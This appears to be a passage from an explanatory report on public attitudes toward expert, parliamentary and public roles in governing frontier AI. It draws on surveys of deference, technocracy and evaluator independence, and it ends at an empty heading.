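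Later surveys found a similar link between deference and support. *Making sense of policy choices*, a telephone survey of 1,015 American adults, found that deferent people were more supportive of federal funding for nanotechnology, while highly religious people were less so. Experts also rely on deference to some extent, which makes sense because even a specialist has to take most of a field on trust. *Value Predispositions, Mass Media, and Attitudes Toward Nanotechnology* (Ho, Scheufele and Corley, 2011) found that deference and trust in scientists influenced how beneficial both experts and the public thought nanotechnology would be, with a larger influence on the public.

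The findings on knowledge are less consistent. Besley lists two analyses of support for funding, both based on American surveys from 2007, and knowledge of nanotechnology significantly predicted support in only one. People who say they have heard more about nanotechnology tend to be slightly more favourable to it, but general attitudes to science have been among the most reliable predictors. One experiment suggested that information mainly prompts people to apply the cultural outlook they already have. Scientists who expect better understanding to make the public welcome a technology will therefore often be disappointed.

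### Whether deferent people want the public kept out

People can support a technology without wanting scientists to govern it. The idea of deference to scientific authority implies that some people do want scientists to govern it, but for years nobody had tested whether deference extended to decisions about how society uses science. Howell and colleagues tested this with a national survey on human gene editing, which raises ethical questions that laboratory work cannot answer. YouGov surveyed 1,600 American adults between December 2016 and January 2017. In an earlier version of the analysis, which Howell describes in detail, she compared the two usual deference statements with trust in university scientists, industry scientists and medical professionals as sources of information, and with the belief that science is the best way to understand the world and produce reliable knowledge.

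All three attitudes were associated with more favourable views of gene editing and of scientists, but they were related differently to support for public involvement. The figures are again standardised coefficients, each adjusted for the other two attitudes and for characteristics such as age, education, religion and politics.

| Attitude | Scientists can guide new technology responsibly | Scientists should consult the public before editing human genes |
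|---|---|---|
| Deference to scientific authority | +0.35 | −0.25 |
| Belief in science as the best knowledge | +0.27 | +0.24 |
| Trust in scientists and medical professionals | +0.21 | no clear link |

Howell found the same pattern when she asked whether citizens should have a say in new regulations on gene editing. Overall, 55% of respondents thought they should. Each extra point of deference on the seven-point scale multiplied the odds of a "yes" by 0.78. If 60% of some group would say yes, so would about 54% of otherwise similar people who were one point more deferent, and about 36% of those who were four points more deferent.

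In the published analysis by Howell and colleagues, trust in scientists predicts *more* support for public involvement, while the other version shows no clear link. People who trust scientists do not want to shut the public out in either version. This matters for interpreting polls on AI, in which large shares of Americans say they trust independent experts to make decisions. Those answers show deference on some sort of decision, but not that respondents want experts to decide alone.

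Strong deference was not the norm in Howell's survey either. The average score for deference was 3.7 out of 7, slightly below neutral, while the average for consulting the public was 5.2. The simple correlation between deference and opposition to consultation was also weak, at 0.14. It became stronger only when Howell compared people with the same regard for science as a form of knowledge. Everything she measured explained only 11% of the variation in views on consultation, so people's reasons for wanting a public say must lie mostly in factors she did not measure.

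People who answered more factual questions about genetics and gene editing correctly were more in favour of consulting the public and giving citizens a say, while people who felt well informed were less in favour of both. Howell warns that these associations are small and could be chance findings in a large sample.

### Trust and perceived risk in AI

Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, looked for similar patterns in a survey of 1,099 American adults conducted from May to July 2023. Respondents rated their trust in the governments and companies involved in AI, and in products such as chatbots and robots. They also rated how much they agreed that AI might harm them, people in the United States or future generations, and that it was likely to cause human extinction. Average trust in both governments (3.1) and companies (3.4) was below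 the midpoint of the seven-point scale.

People with more trust saw less danger, as the idea of a shortcut would predict. Perceived risk correlated at −0.31 with trust in governments, −0.39 with trust in companies (measured by several questions) and −0.43 with trust in AI products. People who trusted the companies were also less likely to support slowing AI development down. The coefficient was −0.21, and it shrank to −0.10 when Bullock and colleagues controlled for perceived risk. This is consistent with the idea that trust in the companies makes AI seem less dangerous and a slowdown therefore less necessary.

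Bullock and colleagues also conclude that people who trust government more are more supportive of regulation, but this finding is more fragile. The simple correlation between trust in governments and support for a slowdown was negative, at −0.28. People who trusted governments usually trusted companies as well (the two correlated at 0.68), and those who trusted companies tended to oppose a slowdown. Trust in governments went with slightly more support only when trust in companies and trust in AI products were held constant, with a coefficient of 0.09. The larger figure of 0.23 comes from an index that also covers whether people think governments have the power to regulate AI, which someone could believe without trusting governments to use that power well.

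These figures also do not show that trust is standing in for knowledge about AI. Siegrist and Cvetkovich's main finding was that trust matters most where people know little. Bullock and colleagues found that trust and perceived risk are linked for AI, but they did not test whether the link is stronger among people who know little about it.

A more general problem with all these surveys is that a correlation doesn't show which attitude influences the other. Someone who trusts AI companies may conclude that AI is safe, or someone who finds AI safe may conclude that the companies are doing a good job. With a correlation of −0.39, trust and perceived risk each account for 15% of the variation in the other, so the data fit both explanations equally well. Both attitudes could also come from a general liking for technology. If that liking correlated at 0.65 with trust and −0.60 with perceived risk,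 it would produce a correlation of −0.39 (0.65 × −0.60) between them even if neither affected the other.

Adding more control variables helps only if researchers have thought of the right ones and measured them well. A one-time survey also cannot show the causes or effects of a change in trust, such as whether better safety reports would make people trust a company more, or whether that trust would reduce their fears. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same people over several years or run experiments, such as giving randomly chosen groups different accounts of who manages a hazard and how well.

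### Whether daily use replaces trust

The comparison with nanotechnology might be misleading because people use AI themselves. Hardly anyone could try out a nanoparticle and form an opinion of it, but a person who talks to a chatbot every day has plenty of evidence of their own. Siegrist and Cvetkovich's reasoning implies that such a person should have less need to rely on the companies or the government.

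Bullock and colleagues combined contact with AI systems and exposure to news or stories about AI in a single measure. People with more exposure were less supportive of slowing AI down (coefficient −0.16), but the link disappeared once the analysis included trust. More exposure also went with more trust, both in AI products (0.49) and in the companies (0.41). Familiarity and trust therefore seem to go together, with no sign here that familiarity replaces trust. The evidence is weak, however, because average exposure in mid-2023 was only 1.4 on a scale from 0 (never) to 5 (daily). We can learn little from the survey about people who use AI for hours a day.

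A better reply to the objection is that using a product teaches people about only some of its risks. Regular users find out how often a chatbot makes mistakes, whether it flatters them and how much of their job it can do. Here they may well trust their own judgement over anyone's assurances. But they learn almost nothing about whether the next model could help someone attack a power grid, or whether its developers could tell if it was deceiving them.

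Heavy users of AI may feel better informed than they are. If Howell's results on gene editing also apply to AI, that feeling could make them less interested in the public having a say. Actual knowledge does not necessarily end reliance on institutions either, since people who did better on Lundgren and Tallberg's factual questions about AI leaned more towards government rules. In Verasight's poll on Anthropic's models, 56% had no opinion, which suggests that many people do not feel able to judge a particular case.

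## Which parts of a decision people hand to experts

People with only vague opinions on an issue can still have firm views about who should settle it and how. Hibbing and Theiss-Morse, in *Stealth Democracy* (2002), argue that many Americans are in this position on most political questions. The two political scientists held focus groups around the country and then ran a national survey in the spring of 1998. They concluded that people would rather not take part in politics, but hate the thought of decision-makers using their position to benefit themselves. Neutral decision-makers with nothing to gain would therefore suit many people well, as long as the public could step in on the rare occasions when it wanted to. (Hence the title: everyone knows that stealth bombers exist, but they seldom show up on radar.)

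In the 1998 survey, 86% agreed that elected officials should "stop talking and just take action", and 60% thought compromise really meant selling out. Theiss-Morse (2002), in *The Perils of Voice and the Desire for Stealth Democracy*, attributes this impatience to a false belief in consensus. About 80% of respondents thought Americans broadly agreed on the country's most important problem, but only 6.5% named crime, the most common answer. Someone who believes everybody wants the same things will see political argument as bickering and running the country as a job for competent specialists.

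Hibbing and Theiss-Morse's measure of this outlook also includes a statement that government would work better if unelected, independent experts made the decisions instead of politicians or the people. Agreement is hard to interpret, because one person might picture a central bank setting interest rates and another might picture the abolition of Congress.

Some of those who agree may not want neutral specialists. *Are Stealth Democrats Really Committed to Democracy?* (2022) uses a November 2018 survey of 1,500 Americans to combine the three statements about talking, compromise and experts into a scale from 0 to 1. People who were very uncomfortable with political disagreement scored 0.08 higher than those who were not uncomfortable. The strongest supporters of leaders who bend the rules and attack rivals scored 0.38 higher than the strongest opponents, which suggests that many "stealth democrats"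 want a protector for their own side. But only one of the statements mentions experts, and wanting officials to stop talking and act sounds much more like support for a strongman than wanting experts to decide does. People's tendency to agree with statements regardless of content may also have inflated the link, since both sets of questions used the agree-disagree format.

### Experts as an alternative to politicians

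Political scientists call support for giving power to unelected experts "technocratic attitudes". *Technocratic attitudes* (Bertsou and Pastorella, 2016) studied this support in 27 EU countries, using data from the 2008 European Values Survey. Respondents said whether "having experts, not government, make decisions according to what they think is best" was a good or bad way to govern. Those with high trust in the national government, parliament and political parties had roughly half the odds of answering favourably. For example, if 60% of people with little trust liked the idea, about 42% of otherwise similar people with high trust would.

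A country's communist past had an even larger effect, multiplying by 2.75 the odds that a respondent favoured rule by experts. Bertsou and Pastorella doubt that nostalgia explains this, because older people in these countries were no keener on rule by experts than younger ones. They think it more likely that one-party rule, and the weak parties that followed it, put people off party politics. Rule by experts remained popular in later surveys. Bertsou and Pastorella report in *Attitudes in established democracies show there is still a place* (2016) that 83% of Poles and 84% of Romanians approved of it in 2015, as did over half of Americans.

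The wording of the question partly explains why distrust predicts the answers. It sets experts against "government", so a person with a low enough opinion of the government might say yes to almost any alternative. Distrustful people may also have the more specific complaint that politicians who want re-election pay too much attention to particular interests. According to *Why do people like technocrats?*, voters with technocratic attitudes hold this view and expect independent experts to look after the general interest.

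Bertsou and Caramani (2020), in *People Haven't Had Enough of Experts*, measured the wish for expertise separately from dislike of politicians. They asked people in nine European countries about expertise, elitism (the belief that leaders know better than ordinary people) and hostility to party politics. Using latent class analysis, which groups people with similar patterns of answers, they found that about 12% had a technocratic profile.

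*The Ideological Profile of the Technocratic Citizen*, a later study by Bertsou, Caramani and Koedam, covered seven European countries, Australia and the United States. Three of the seven groups it identified are relevant here. The scores are average agreement on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Group | Share of sample | Expertise | Hostility to party politics | Elitism | Populism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
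| Technocratic | 16% | 6.0 | 4.8 | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| Populist | 14% | 6.0 | 6.0 | 3.5 | 6.2 |
| Party-democratic | 15% | 4.4 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 4.2 |

Populists, who think the people should make the most important decisions, wanted expertise just as much as the technocratic group did. Someone can hold both views, because one of the statements about expertise was "The problems facing my country require experts to solve them", which is compatible with wanting the public to choose among the solutions. The technocratic group trusted politics less than party democrats did but more than populists did, so the most distrustful people do not necessarily want experts in charge.

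In the University of St. Gallen's *Technocratic attitudes in Europe and the US* (2025), 11.5% of American respondents belonged to the technocratic group in December 2020. The share across ten countries was 15.2%, moderately higher than before the pandemic. Far more people approve of experts governing when asked about it in a single question. The gap is partly a matter of definition, since people must give a whole pattern of answers to be counted in the group, but it also suggests that many people who like the idea do not generally want experts to replace politicians.

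### Designing, deciding and overseeing

People who want more expertise in government might want experts to design policies, choose between them or oversee how officials carry them out. Bertsou's *Bring in the Experts?* separated these tasks in a conjoint experiment with 7,357 adults in Germany, France, the Netherlands, Italy, Greece, Poland and Romania in the summer and autumn of 2017. Each participant chose between two ways of making policy on a single issue. The experiment varied who designed the plan, who made the final decision and who oversaw its implementation and progress.

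The table shows how many percentage points each body gained or lost compared with the elected one. An asterisk marks results too close to zero to rule out chance.

| Task | Elected body | Independent experts | EU institutions | National referendum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designing the policy | National government | +9 | −2 | not an option |
| Taking the final decision | Vote in the national parliament | 0* | −7 | +5 |
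| Overseeing implementation | Parliamentary committee from all parties | +9 | 0* | not an option |

People preferred experts to politicians for designing and overseeing a policy. For the final decision, they were on average close to indifferent between experts and parliament, with an estimated difference of 0.3 points in the experts' favour (95% confidence interval from about −2 to +3).

Bertsou's regression also predicts how often people would choose a complete arrangement. If elected bodies do everything, the figure is 45%. It rises to 63% if experts design and oversee the policy, whether parliament or the experts make the decision. The most popular arrangement, at 68%, is for experts to design and oversee the policy while the public votes on it.

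This average does not seem to hide much disagreement between countries. Only Poles had a clear preference, favoring parliament by 8 points. Yet two years earlier, 83% of Poles had approved of experts governing instead of the government. In Romania, where 84% had approved, experts had an advantage of only half a point over parliament as final decision-makers. Approval of rule by experts in the abstract is evidently a poor guide to what people choose when parliament is the alternative and experts can have other roles.

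Bertsou's results also support the idea that distrust of politicians drives much of the demand for experts. Respondents with high trust in national politics did not prefer experts to elected representatives. Each step down the trust scale added 3.5 points to the advantage of expert design and about 2 points to that of expert oversight. But it also added about 3 points to the appeal of a referendum, which gives experts no power. Distrustful people apparently want somebody other than politicians to be in charge, whether experts or the public.

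The results differed by issue. These are the points experts gained or lost compared with elected bodies. An asterisk again marks results that could be due to chance.

| Issue | Designing | Deciding | Overseeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon emissions and climate change | +18.1 | +7.5 | +12.9 |
| Security and counter-terrorism | +10.3 | −4.1* | +11.8 |
| Taxation, wages and pensions | +5.3 | +2.3* | +9.1 |
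| Immigration and refugee settlement | +7.0 | −4.1* | +6.9 |
| Civil partnership and same-sex marriage | +5.8 | −2.8* | +5.0 |

(Bertsou's discussion of the climate results gives 18 points for overseeing as well as for designing, but her regression table and significance tests both put overseeing at about 13.)

Climate policy was the only issue on which people preferred experts to parliament for the final decision. One possible reason is that climate change is a technical subject, although people did not prefer experts as decision-makers on counter-terrorism, which is also technical. Another is that some respondents may have guessed what climate experts would decide and liked the expected result. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because Bertsou did not tell respondents what anyone would decide.

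The elected alternative to experts also differed by task, which makes the tasks harder to compare. It was the national government for design and a committee from all political parties for oversight. People may expect such a committee to argue endlessly. The 9 points for oversight are therefore evidence that people prefer experts to a group of politicians. Respondents could not choose a professional regulator for any task, and experts might do less well against one.

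### Who gets the last word

Often one body advises and another decides. Vittori, Rojon and Pilet (2024), in *Beyond parliamentarism*, tested such combinations on 5,008 Italians in August 2021. Participants read that Italy would introduce a new inheritance tax and, separately, that it would legalise soft drugs. For each decision, they read one of 12 accounts of how the country had reached it. Parliament, citizens in a referendum or a technocratic government made the final decision, and the account mentioned consultation with neither, one or both of the other groups. Participants rated how acceptable this way of deciding was on a scale from 1 to 7.

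Letting a technocratic government decide alone was no more acceptable than letting parliament decide alone. On the inheritance tax, people who favoured such taxes seemed to like it even less. Referendums generally did best, although on soft drugs their advantage over parliament was clear only among people who disliked the policy. (Whether people liked the policy mattered more than who had decided it.)

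Experts were more useful as advisers than as decision-makers. People who opposed the inheritance tax found parliament's decision more acceptable if a group of experts had advised parliament first. The effect among supporters of the tax was in the same direction but was not statistically significant at the 5% level. Consulting citizens before parliament decided made no clear difference, even though letting citizens decide was popular, so people seem to have valued their fellow citizens' votes more than their advice.

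That conclusion needs some caution, because the advisers in the experiment always supported the policy. A person who read that experts had backed the tax may have become more confident that it was a good idea, without caring much about the procedure. Vittori and colleagues also described the experts differently in their two roles, calling advisers "a group of experts" and decision-makers a "technocratic government". Italy had a technocratic government at the time, under Mario Draghi, so some of the ratings may have reflected opinions of his cabinet.

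British evidence supports the same conclusion without these complications. Dommett and Temple commissioned a YouGov survey in which 50% of respondents wanted political parties to consider experts' opinions more than half the time. The figure was 65% for the general public, 43% for potential voters and 39% for party members. In three workshops with party activists and members of the public, participants were comfortable with experts informing parties and helping them draw up policy, but many were uneasy about giving experts any power to decide. Three workshops cannot show how common this unease is, but they show that people distinguish between advising and deciding when they have time to talk.

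### A rule on releasing dangerous models

No published experiment appears to have divided a rule on AI into these tasks and asked people who should do each one. Lundgren and Tallberg varied who would develop AI rules but not who would adopt or enforce them, and they did not include experts among the choices. What the public would want for frontier AI therefore has to be inferred from studies of other policies, mostly in Europe.

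Suppose a government wants to stop companies from releasing models that could give serious help with cyberattacks. Someone has to draft a standard specifying which tests companies must run and which results would block a release, and someone has to decide whether that standard becomes law. If it does, someone has to check that companies run the tests properly and report the results honestly.

If people see AI much as Bertsou's respondents saw most issues, they will prefer experts to politicians to draft the standard and check compliance, and they won't much mind whether parliament or an expert committee adopts it. They will want experts to adopt it too if they see AI as more like climate change, but probably won't if they see it as more like counter-terrorism. A rule about cyberattacks resembles both, because it depends on scientific tests and concerns national security. The inference is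 therefore weakest for the final decision to adopt the standard.

It is stronger for checking compliance, where experts had an advantage on all five issues, but Bertsou compared experts only with politicians and EU institutions. For frontier AI, the realistic alternatives also include a regulator and the company's own safety team. In American polls, independent experts came far ahead of AI companies, which suggests that people would prefer outside experts to the company. The polls are much weaker evidence that people would prefer experts to a regulator, which might well employ those experts in practice.

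Drafting is also hard to separate from deciding. If the experts' draft blocks any model that gives real help to more than one in fifty testers, they have already judged how much danger is acceptable, and parliament can only accept or reject that judgement. Parliament could choose the level of danger itself if the experts instead presented several limits, such as one in fifty and one in two hundred, and estimated what each would cost and how many attacks it might prevent. Bertsou's respondents read only that experts would design "a policy plan", so their support for expert design could cover either arrangement. The unease in Dommett and Temple's workshops is a reason to think people would prefer several options.

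A similar problem arises when a company asks to release a model. If the law sets a precise limit, approval mostly means comparing test results with that limit, which is close to the oversight people readily give to experts. If the law merely forbids "unacceptable risk", each approval requires a new decision about how much risk to accept. Even a precise law will leave gaps, because a new model may have a dangerous ability that nobody thought to test for. Someone then has to decide, without a rule, whether to hold the model back. Public support for experts as inspectors is not good evidence that people would want them to make that decision alone.

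## Why independence matters more than expertise alone

The engineers who build a frontier model usually know more about it than any outside inspector, so people who cared only about expertise would leave the checking to the company's own safety team. But in Verasight's June 2026 poll, only 15% of Americans gave the companies the final say, even though that answer option described the companies as knowing more than regulators. Knowledge is therefore not enough, and the obvious thing the companies lack is independence. Experiments only partly support this explanation. In most of them, expertise made the larger difference, and independence mattered mainly as a reason to believe someone who already seemed competent.

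### Competence and motive

Relying on someone's word means judging whether they can find out the truth (competence) and whether they will report it (motive). *Bureaucratic Responsiveness and Legitimacy* (Mazepus and Rimkutė, 2026) makes a similar distinction for public agencies. It defines competence as having the knowledge and expertise to do the job effectively, while perceptions of intent concern whether the agency is benevolent and acts in the public's interest. Independence is evidence about motive, because an inspector who gains nothing from a favourable verdict has less reason to give a false one.

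A simple calculation shows how the two combine. Let $c$ be the chance that an inspector finds the danger in a dangerous model, and $h$ the chance that the inspector reports a danger after finding it. A dangerous model then gets a clean report with probability

$$P(\text{clean report}\mid\text{dangerous})=1-ch$$

Independence can make up for a moderate gap in skill, but not a large one. Suppose that a company's team detects 95% of dangerous models but reports only half of those it detects, while an outside group detects 75% and reports them all. The company then clears about 53% of dangerous models, and the outside group clears 25%. If one model in five is dangerous and neither group raises false alarms, a model has a 12% chance of being dangerous after the company clears it, compared with 6% after the outside group does. But if the outside group detected only 30% of dangerous models, that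 chance would be 15%, which is worse than the company's.

Surveys on AI seldom separate trust in companies' motives from trust in their competence. Bullock and colleagues asked Americans whether they trusted the creators of large language models to put safety over profits, which concerns motive, and whether they trusted the creators of an AI to control all its current and future versions, which concerns competence. But they then averaged these answers with answers to a general question about trust in companies, so readers cannot tell from the score whether people distrust AI companies' motives, their competence, or both.

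### Ministers with and without a party

Government ministers make a better test because a party politician may know a subject well and an outsider may know nothing about it. *Why do people like technocrats?*, by Marlier, Kaltenegger and Ennser-Jedenastik, reports an experiment with 3,072 Austrians in October 2022 that varied independence and expertise separately. Each participant read about a new minister of economic affairs and a new minister of education. The ministers either belonged to no party or were long-standing members of the Austrian People's Party, which held the most important ministries at the time. Each had worked either as an office clerk or in a relevant senior job. Participants rated each minister's subject-matter expertise from 0 to 10, and the published regression gives these average scores.

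| Minister | Previous job | No party | Party member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic affairs | Office clerk | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| Economic affairs | Managing director of a retail company | 5.7 | 5.2 |
| Education | Office clerk | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| Education | Headmaster of a secondary school | 6.2 | 5.8 |

Experience mattered far more than party. On average, a relevant job added 1.4 points for economic affairs and 2.7 for education, while party membership took away 0.4 and 0.2. Party membership also made experience count for less, by 18% for the managing director and 11% for the headmaster. People would behave like this if they combined competence and motive roughly as in the formula above, where skill is worth less in someone who may not use it honestly. (Neither reduction was statistically significant at the 5% level by itself, but the two together were.)

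The question favoured expertise because participants rated only how much the minister knew. Joining a party doesn't change what someone knows about running a school, yet membership still lowered the scores. Independence might have mattered more if participants had rated whether the minister would serve the public.

The penalty came mostly from people who disliked the party. Among those least likely to vote for it, the membership penalty for the minister of economic affairs was 0.8 points, more than half the size of the gain from running a company. Among the party's supporters, the penalty disappeared. People seem to object more to ties with a side they dislike than to ties in general. If the same is true of AI, someone who admires the AI companies may see nothing wrong with an evaluator who depends on them.

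Party ties also had an advantage, as participants expected party members to win slightly more support for their reforms from the governing parties and the federal states. Such ties might help an official who has to get an AI law through parliament, but they would be of little use to an evaluator who runs safety tests.

### Professors, officials and executives

*Which political outsiders do Europeans prefer as ministers?* (Rojon, Pilet and colleagues, 2023) compared three kinds of people who can all claim expertise. In the winter of 2021–22, about 24,000 people in 15 European countries rated how they would feel about a university professor, a high-ranking civil servant or a business executive becoming a minister, as well as a member of parliament or a former minister. In 14 countries, more people preferred professors to politicians than the reverse. Civil servants and executives had the same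 advantage in only a few countries, including Poland, Italy and Spain.

Senior officials know how government works and executives know how to run large organisations, but this practical skill does not guarantee them support. Professors, however, may be popular as much for their learning as for their independence, since people who wanted more expertise in government were especially likely to prefer them.

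Distrust of politicians increased support for all three groups, though less for civil servants, whom people often rated much like politicians. This fits the idea that distrustful people want someone far removed from politics. But the comparison between countries does not fit it. Preference for civil servants over politicians was lower in Denmark, the Netherlands and Finland, where the civil service is fairly independent of the parties, than in Italy and Spain, where it is less independent. This may be because Danes and Finns think better of their politicians, which would leave civil servants less of an advantage.

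### When independence makes no difference

The clearest evidence against the importance of independence comes from an experiment about a regulator. Mazepus and Rimkutė told 1,519 people in Slovakia and Finland a story in which the European Food Safety Authority gave advice on storing aged meat and the national parliament pressed it to change that advice. Whether the agency gave in or refused had no direct effect on how legitimate people thought it was. People did see it as more legitimate when a respected scientific authority endorsed the advice, and when the agency communicated warmly, for instance by expressing empathy.

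This result is hard to explain if people value independence for its own sake, and easier to explain if they care about motive. Mazepus and Rimkutė treat warmth as a sign of good intent, and warmth worked in both countries. Standing up to parliament may have been a poor sign of good intent, because many people think elected representatives are entitled to press an agency. A regulator that stood up to a company with money at stake might have gained more.

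*Citizens' perceptions of the legitimacy of independent agencies* (Rimkutė and Mazepus, 2025) reports an earlier experiment on the same food agency's finding that the weedkiller glyphosate does not cause cancer. The 1,476 Dutch participants considered the agency more legitimate if they had read about the scientific basis of its work. A bad reputation substantially reduced the agency's perceived legitimacy, while a good one made little difference. Evidence of expertise reduced the damage from a bad reputation.

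The passage about the agency's scientific standards also told participants that the agency relied on *independent* experts and chose them by objective criteria. The passage's effect may therefore be due to independence as well as expertise.

Independence matters more when all the candidates seem to know their subject, as is normally the case with frontier AI. The experiments do not show that people prefer an independent amateur to an expert with a conflict of interest. The Austrians thought little of the office clerks, whether or not the clerks had a party affiliation.

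### AI experts who doubt AI companies

Much of the skill needed to evaluate frontier models is inside the companies that build them, and those companies also control access to unreleased models. Outsiders might therefore be suspicious simply because they know less. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) provides a way to check this. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and put many of the same questions to 1,013 AI experts between August and October. Pew found the experts among authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences.

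| View | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive impact on the United States over the next 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 11% | 47% |
| AI will benefit them personally | 24% | 76% |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively | 62% | 53% |
| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% | 55% |

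The experts were far more optimistic than the public about the technology, but had almost as little confidence in the companies. Most people in both groups also worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. People who know the field largely share the public's low opinion of the companies, so ignorance cannot be the main reason for it. That opinion has also been stable. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults that February and again found that 59% had little or no confidence in the companies, as The Next Web (2026) reported.

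The experts' views varied with their employer. Among those at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in the companies, compared with 39% of those at private businesses. Being paid by an industry may well make people think better of it. But company employees may also know about safety work that academics never see, and people who distrust the industry may avoid working in it. The two groups had about the same confidence in the government, so the employees were not simply more trusting in general. Employees could also be critical, and one told the interviewers that responsibility did not necessarily weigh as heavily as it should in decisions about what to build and how fast to release it.

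Survey results on what experts think also depend on who is in the sample. The overall figure of 55% is much closer to the academics' answer than to the company employees', so the sample probably included far more academics. Equal numbers of each would have given about 50%. The gap between men and women was even larger, with 63% of male experts and 36% of female experts expecting AI to have a positive impact on the country. A panel of independent experts could be more or less worried about AI depending on who chose its members.

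### Does it matter who delivers the message?

If people judge the motives of a source, the same statement about AI should persuade them more when it comes from someone they trust. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) tested this with 2,142 Americans. A control group read nothing. The others read either that AI could greatly reduce the energy that buildings use or that AI could use as much electricity as a country. Half of the texts cited a scientific source and half cited a news article. Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to +100 (positive).

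| Message | Scientific source | News article |
|---|---|---|
| AI saves energy | +20 | +21 |
| AI uses a lot of energy | −28 | −30 |

(The figures are differences from the control group, in points.)

Brodeur and colleagues found that the content of a message mattered a great deal, while its source hardly mattered. The source made a statistically significant difference to only one of more than a dozen outcomes, the appeal of an AI-enabled fridge. Scientists were about 9 points more persuasive than the news on that subject, but with so many outcomes, chance alone could easily have produced one such result.

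However, the experiment compared fairly similar sources. The scientific and news versions contained the same figures, and the news articles reported on research. More importantly, neither scientists nor journalists obviously profit from good news about AI. The experiment did not include a message from an AI company, so it provides little evidence about how people react to a source with a financial interest.

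Even so, a company's message might also have persuaded people. Brodeur and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on home heating in which the messengers differed in both knowledge and trustworthiness, and the choice of messenger made no difference there either. People may pay more attention to the source when they choose an inspector than when they read a short text full of concrete numbers. If so, a company could trail other sources in every poll on public trust and still persuade many people with a well-written safety report.

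### What would make an AI evaluator independent

An evaluator can call itself independent while relying on the company it evaluates for money, information or future jobs. Proposals for outside auditing try to address this. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) suggests giving third-party auditors privileged and secure access to a developer's private information, partly because a company has doubtful incentives to report accurately on itself. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) argues that audits can build trust only if people trust the auditors and a failed audit has real consequences. It adds that auditors need strong incentives to report accurately and protection when they raise concerns. Financial auditors already work under formal independence rules, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites the American and European ones.

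Pay is the most familiar threat to independence. An evaluator that earns 80% of its income from one AI company could go out of business if it offends that company, while one that earns 5% could afford to lose the contract. Free computing power or early access to a model can create the same dependence. A common fund would weaken the financial link between evaluator and company, especially if somebody other than the company chose which evaluator to pay. Government funding would remove that link, but ministers who want their country's companies to succeed may put pressure on the evaluator.

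Access to a model affects both an evaluator's competence and its motives. An evaluator who can use only the public version has no reason to please the developer, but will miss dangers that appear only when the safeguards are off. Fuller access makes those dangers easier to find. But if the company grants that access as a favour, the evaluator has a reason to be gentle, because a harsh report could end it. A right to access that the company cannot withdraw would avoid this problem. At present, evaluators mostly get access by agreement with the companies.

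The right to publish matters even if every evaluator is completely honest. Suppose a company hires three evaluators, each of whom misses a quarter of dangerous models, and publishes only the most favourable report. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that at least one of them clears a dangerous model is

$$1-0.75^3\approx 0.58$$

Then 58% of dangerous models would get a published clean report instead of 25%, even though nobody had lied. Evaluators can prevent this by publishing without the company's approval, or at least by announcing every evaluation before it starts, so that people notice if a report never appears. A company may need to remove some details, such as instructions for an attack that the tests uncovered, but it doesn't need the power to remove the verdict.

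Career ties are the hardest of these problems to solve. Many people who can evaluate frontier models have worked for the companies, own shares in them or might want a job there. University researchers can have these ties too, since companies fund some academic research and hire many of the people who do it. Evaluators can disclose their ties, sell their shares and wait a year or two before they assess a former employer. Barring everyone who has ever worked for an AI company would remove more of these ties, but it would exclude many of the people who know best where to look for dangers. If those who remained found only 30% of the dangers, the public would be worse off than with the half-honest company team in the earlier example.

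## Accepting unwelcome verdicts and divided experts

Polls about who should decide on AI seldom tell people what the decision will be, so they measure deference before anyone has had to accept an unwelcome decision. Even an evaluator with no ties to any company will eventually reach a verdict that many people dislike, such as holding back a model that hospitals want or approving one that a worried public wanted stopped. Other experts who seem equally qualified may also publicly disagree with the verdict.

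### Choosing whoever agrees with you

Some people may choose a decision-maker by guessing what each candidate would decide. *Parliament, people or technocrats?* (Beiser-McGrath, 2021) builds on spatial models of voting, which place voters and parties on a line and assume that people prefer whoever is closest to them. Here the line represents positions on a policy, and people compare their own ideal policy with the status quo, what experts favour and what society as a whole favours. Someone far from the status quo has a reason to take the decision away from parliament. Whether they would give it to experts or to their fellow citizens depends on which is closer.

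This hypothetical example rates the strictness of AI rules from 0 (companies may release whatever they like) to 10 (nobody may build a more capable model). A woman's ideal is 7, Parliament has left the rules at 3, and the public on average wants 8.5. The table shows whom she prefers as the experts' position changes and everything else stays the same.

| Experts' position | Her distance from parliament's policy | Her distance from the experts | Her distance from the public | Whom she wants to decide |
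|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 1 | 1.5 | Experts |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 1.5 | The public, in a referendum |
| 9 | 4 | 2 | 1.5 | The public, in a referendum |

The experts know the same amount in each row, but she supports them only when their position is between 5.5 and 8.5. Her neighbour, whose ideal is 2, wants parliament to decide in all three cases because its policy is only one point from his ideal.

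Neither of them is deferring to anybody, since both treat the choice of decision-maker as a way of getting the policy they already want. To see what deference could add, give the experts a credit $g$ for knowing more than she does, and let $s$ stand for how much she cares about the issue. Her score for the experts is then

$$g-s\,|x-e|$$

where $x$ is her ideal and $e$ is the experts' position. The public gets no credit, so its score is just $-s$ times its distance from her. Put the experts at 5, two points away, and set $g$ to 1. If she cares only mildly ($s=1$), the experts score −1 and the public −1.5, so she defers to the experts even though the public is closer to her. If she cares a lot ($s=3$), the experts score −5 and the public −4.5, and she wants a referendum. The same respect for expertise tips the balance on a minor issue but not on one that matters to her.

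Beiser-McGrath likewise expected distance to matter more on issues that a person finds important. Survey experiments in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom supported the theory. The theory is also consistent with the possibility that Bertsou's respondents favoured experts on climate policy because they expected to like the result.

On frontier AI, however, most people have to guess what experts want. A woman whose ideal is 7 might assume that anyone who understands AI must work for the industry, place the experts at 3 and reject a panel that in fact agrees with her. Research on referendums has found that people also systematically misjudge what the majority thinks, and that they favour a vote more when they expect the majority to agree with them.

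### When the verdict goes against you

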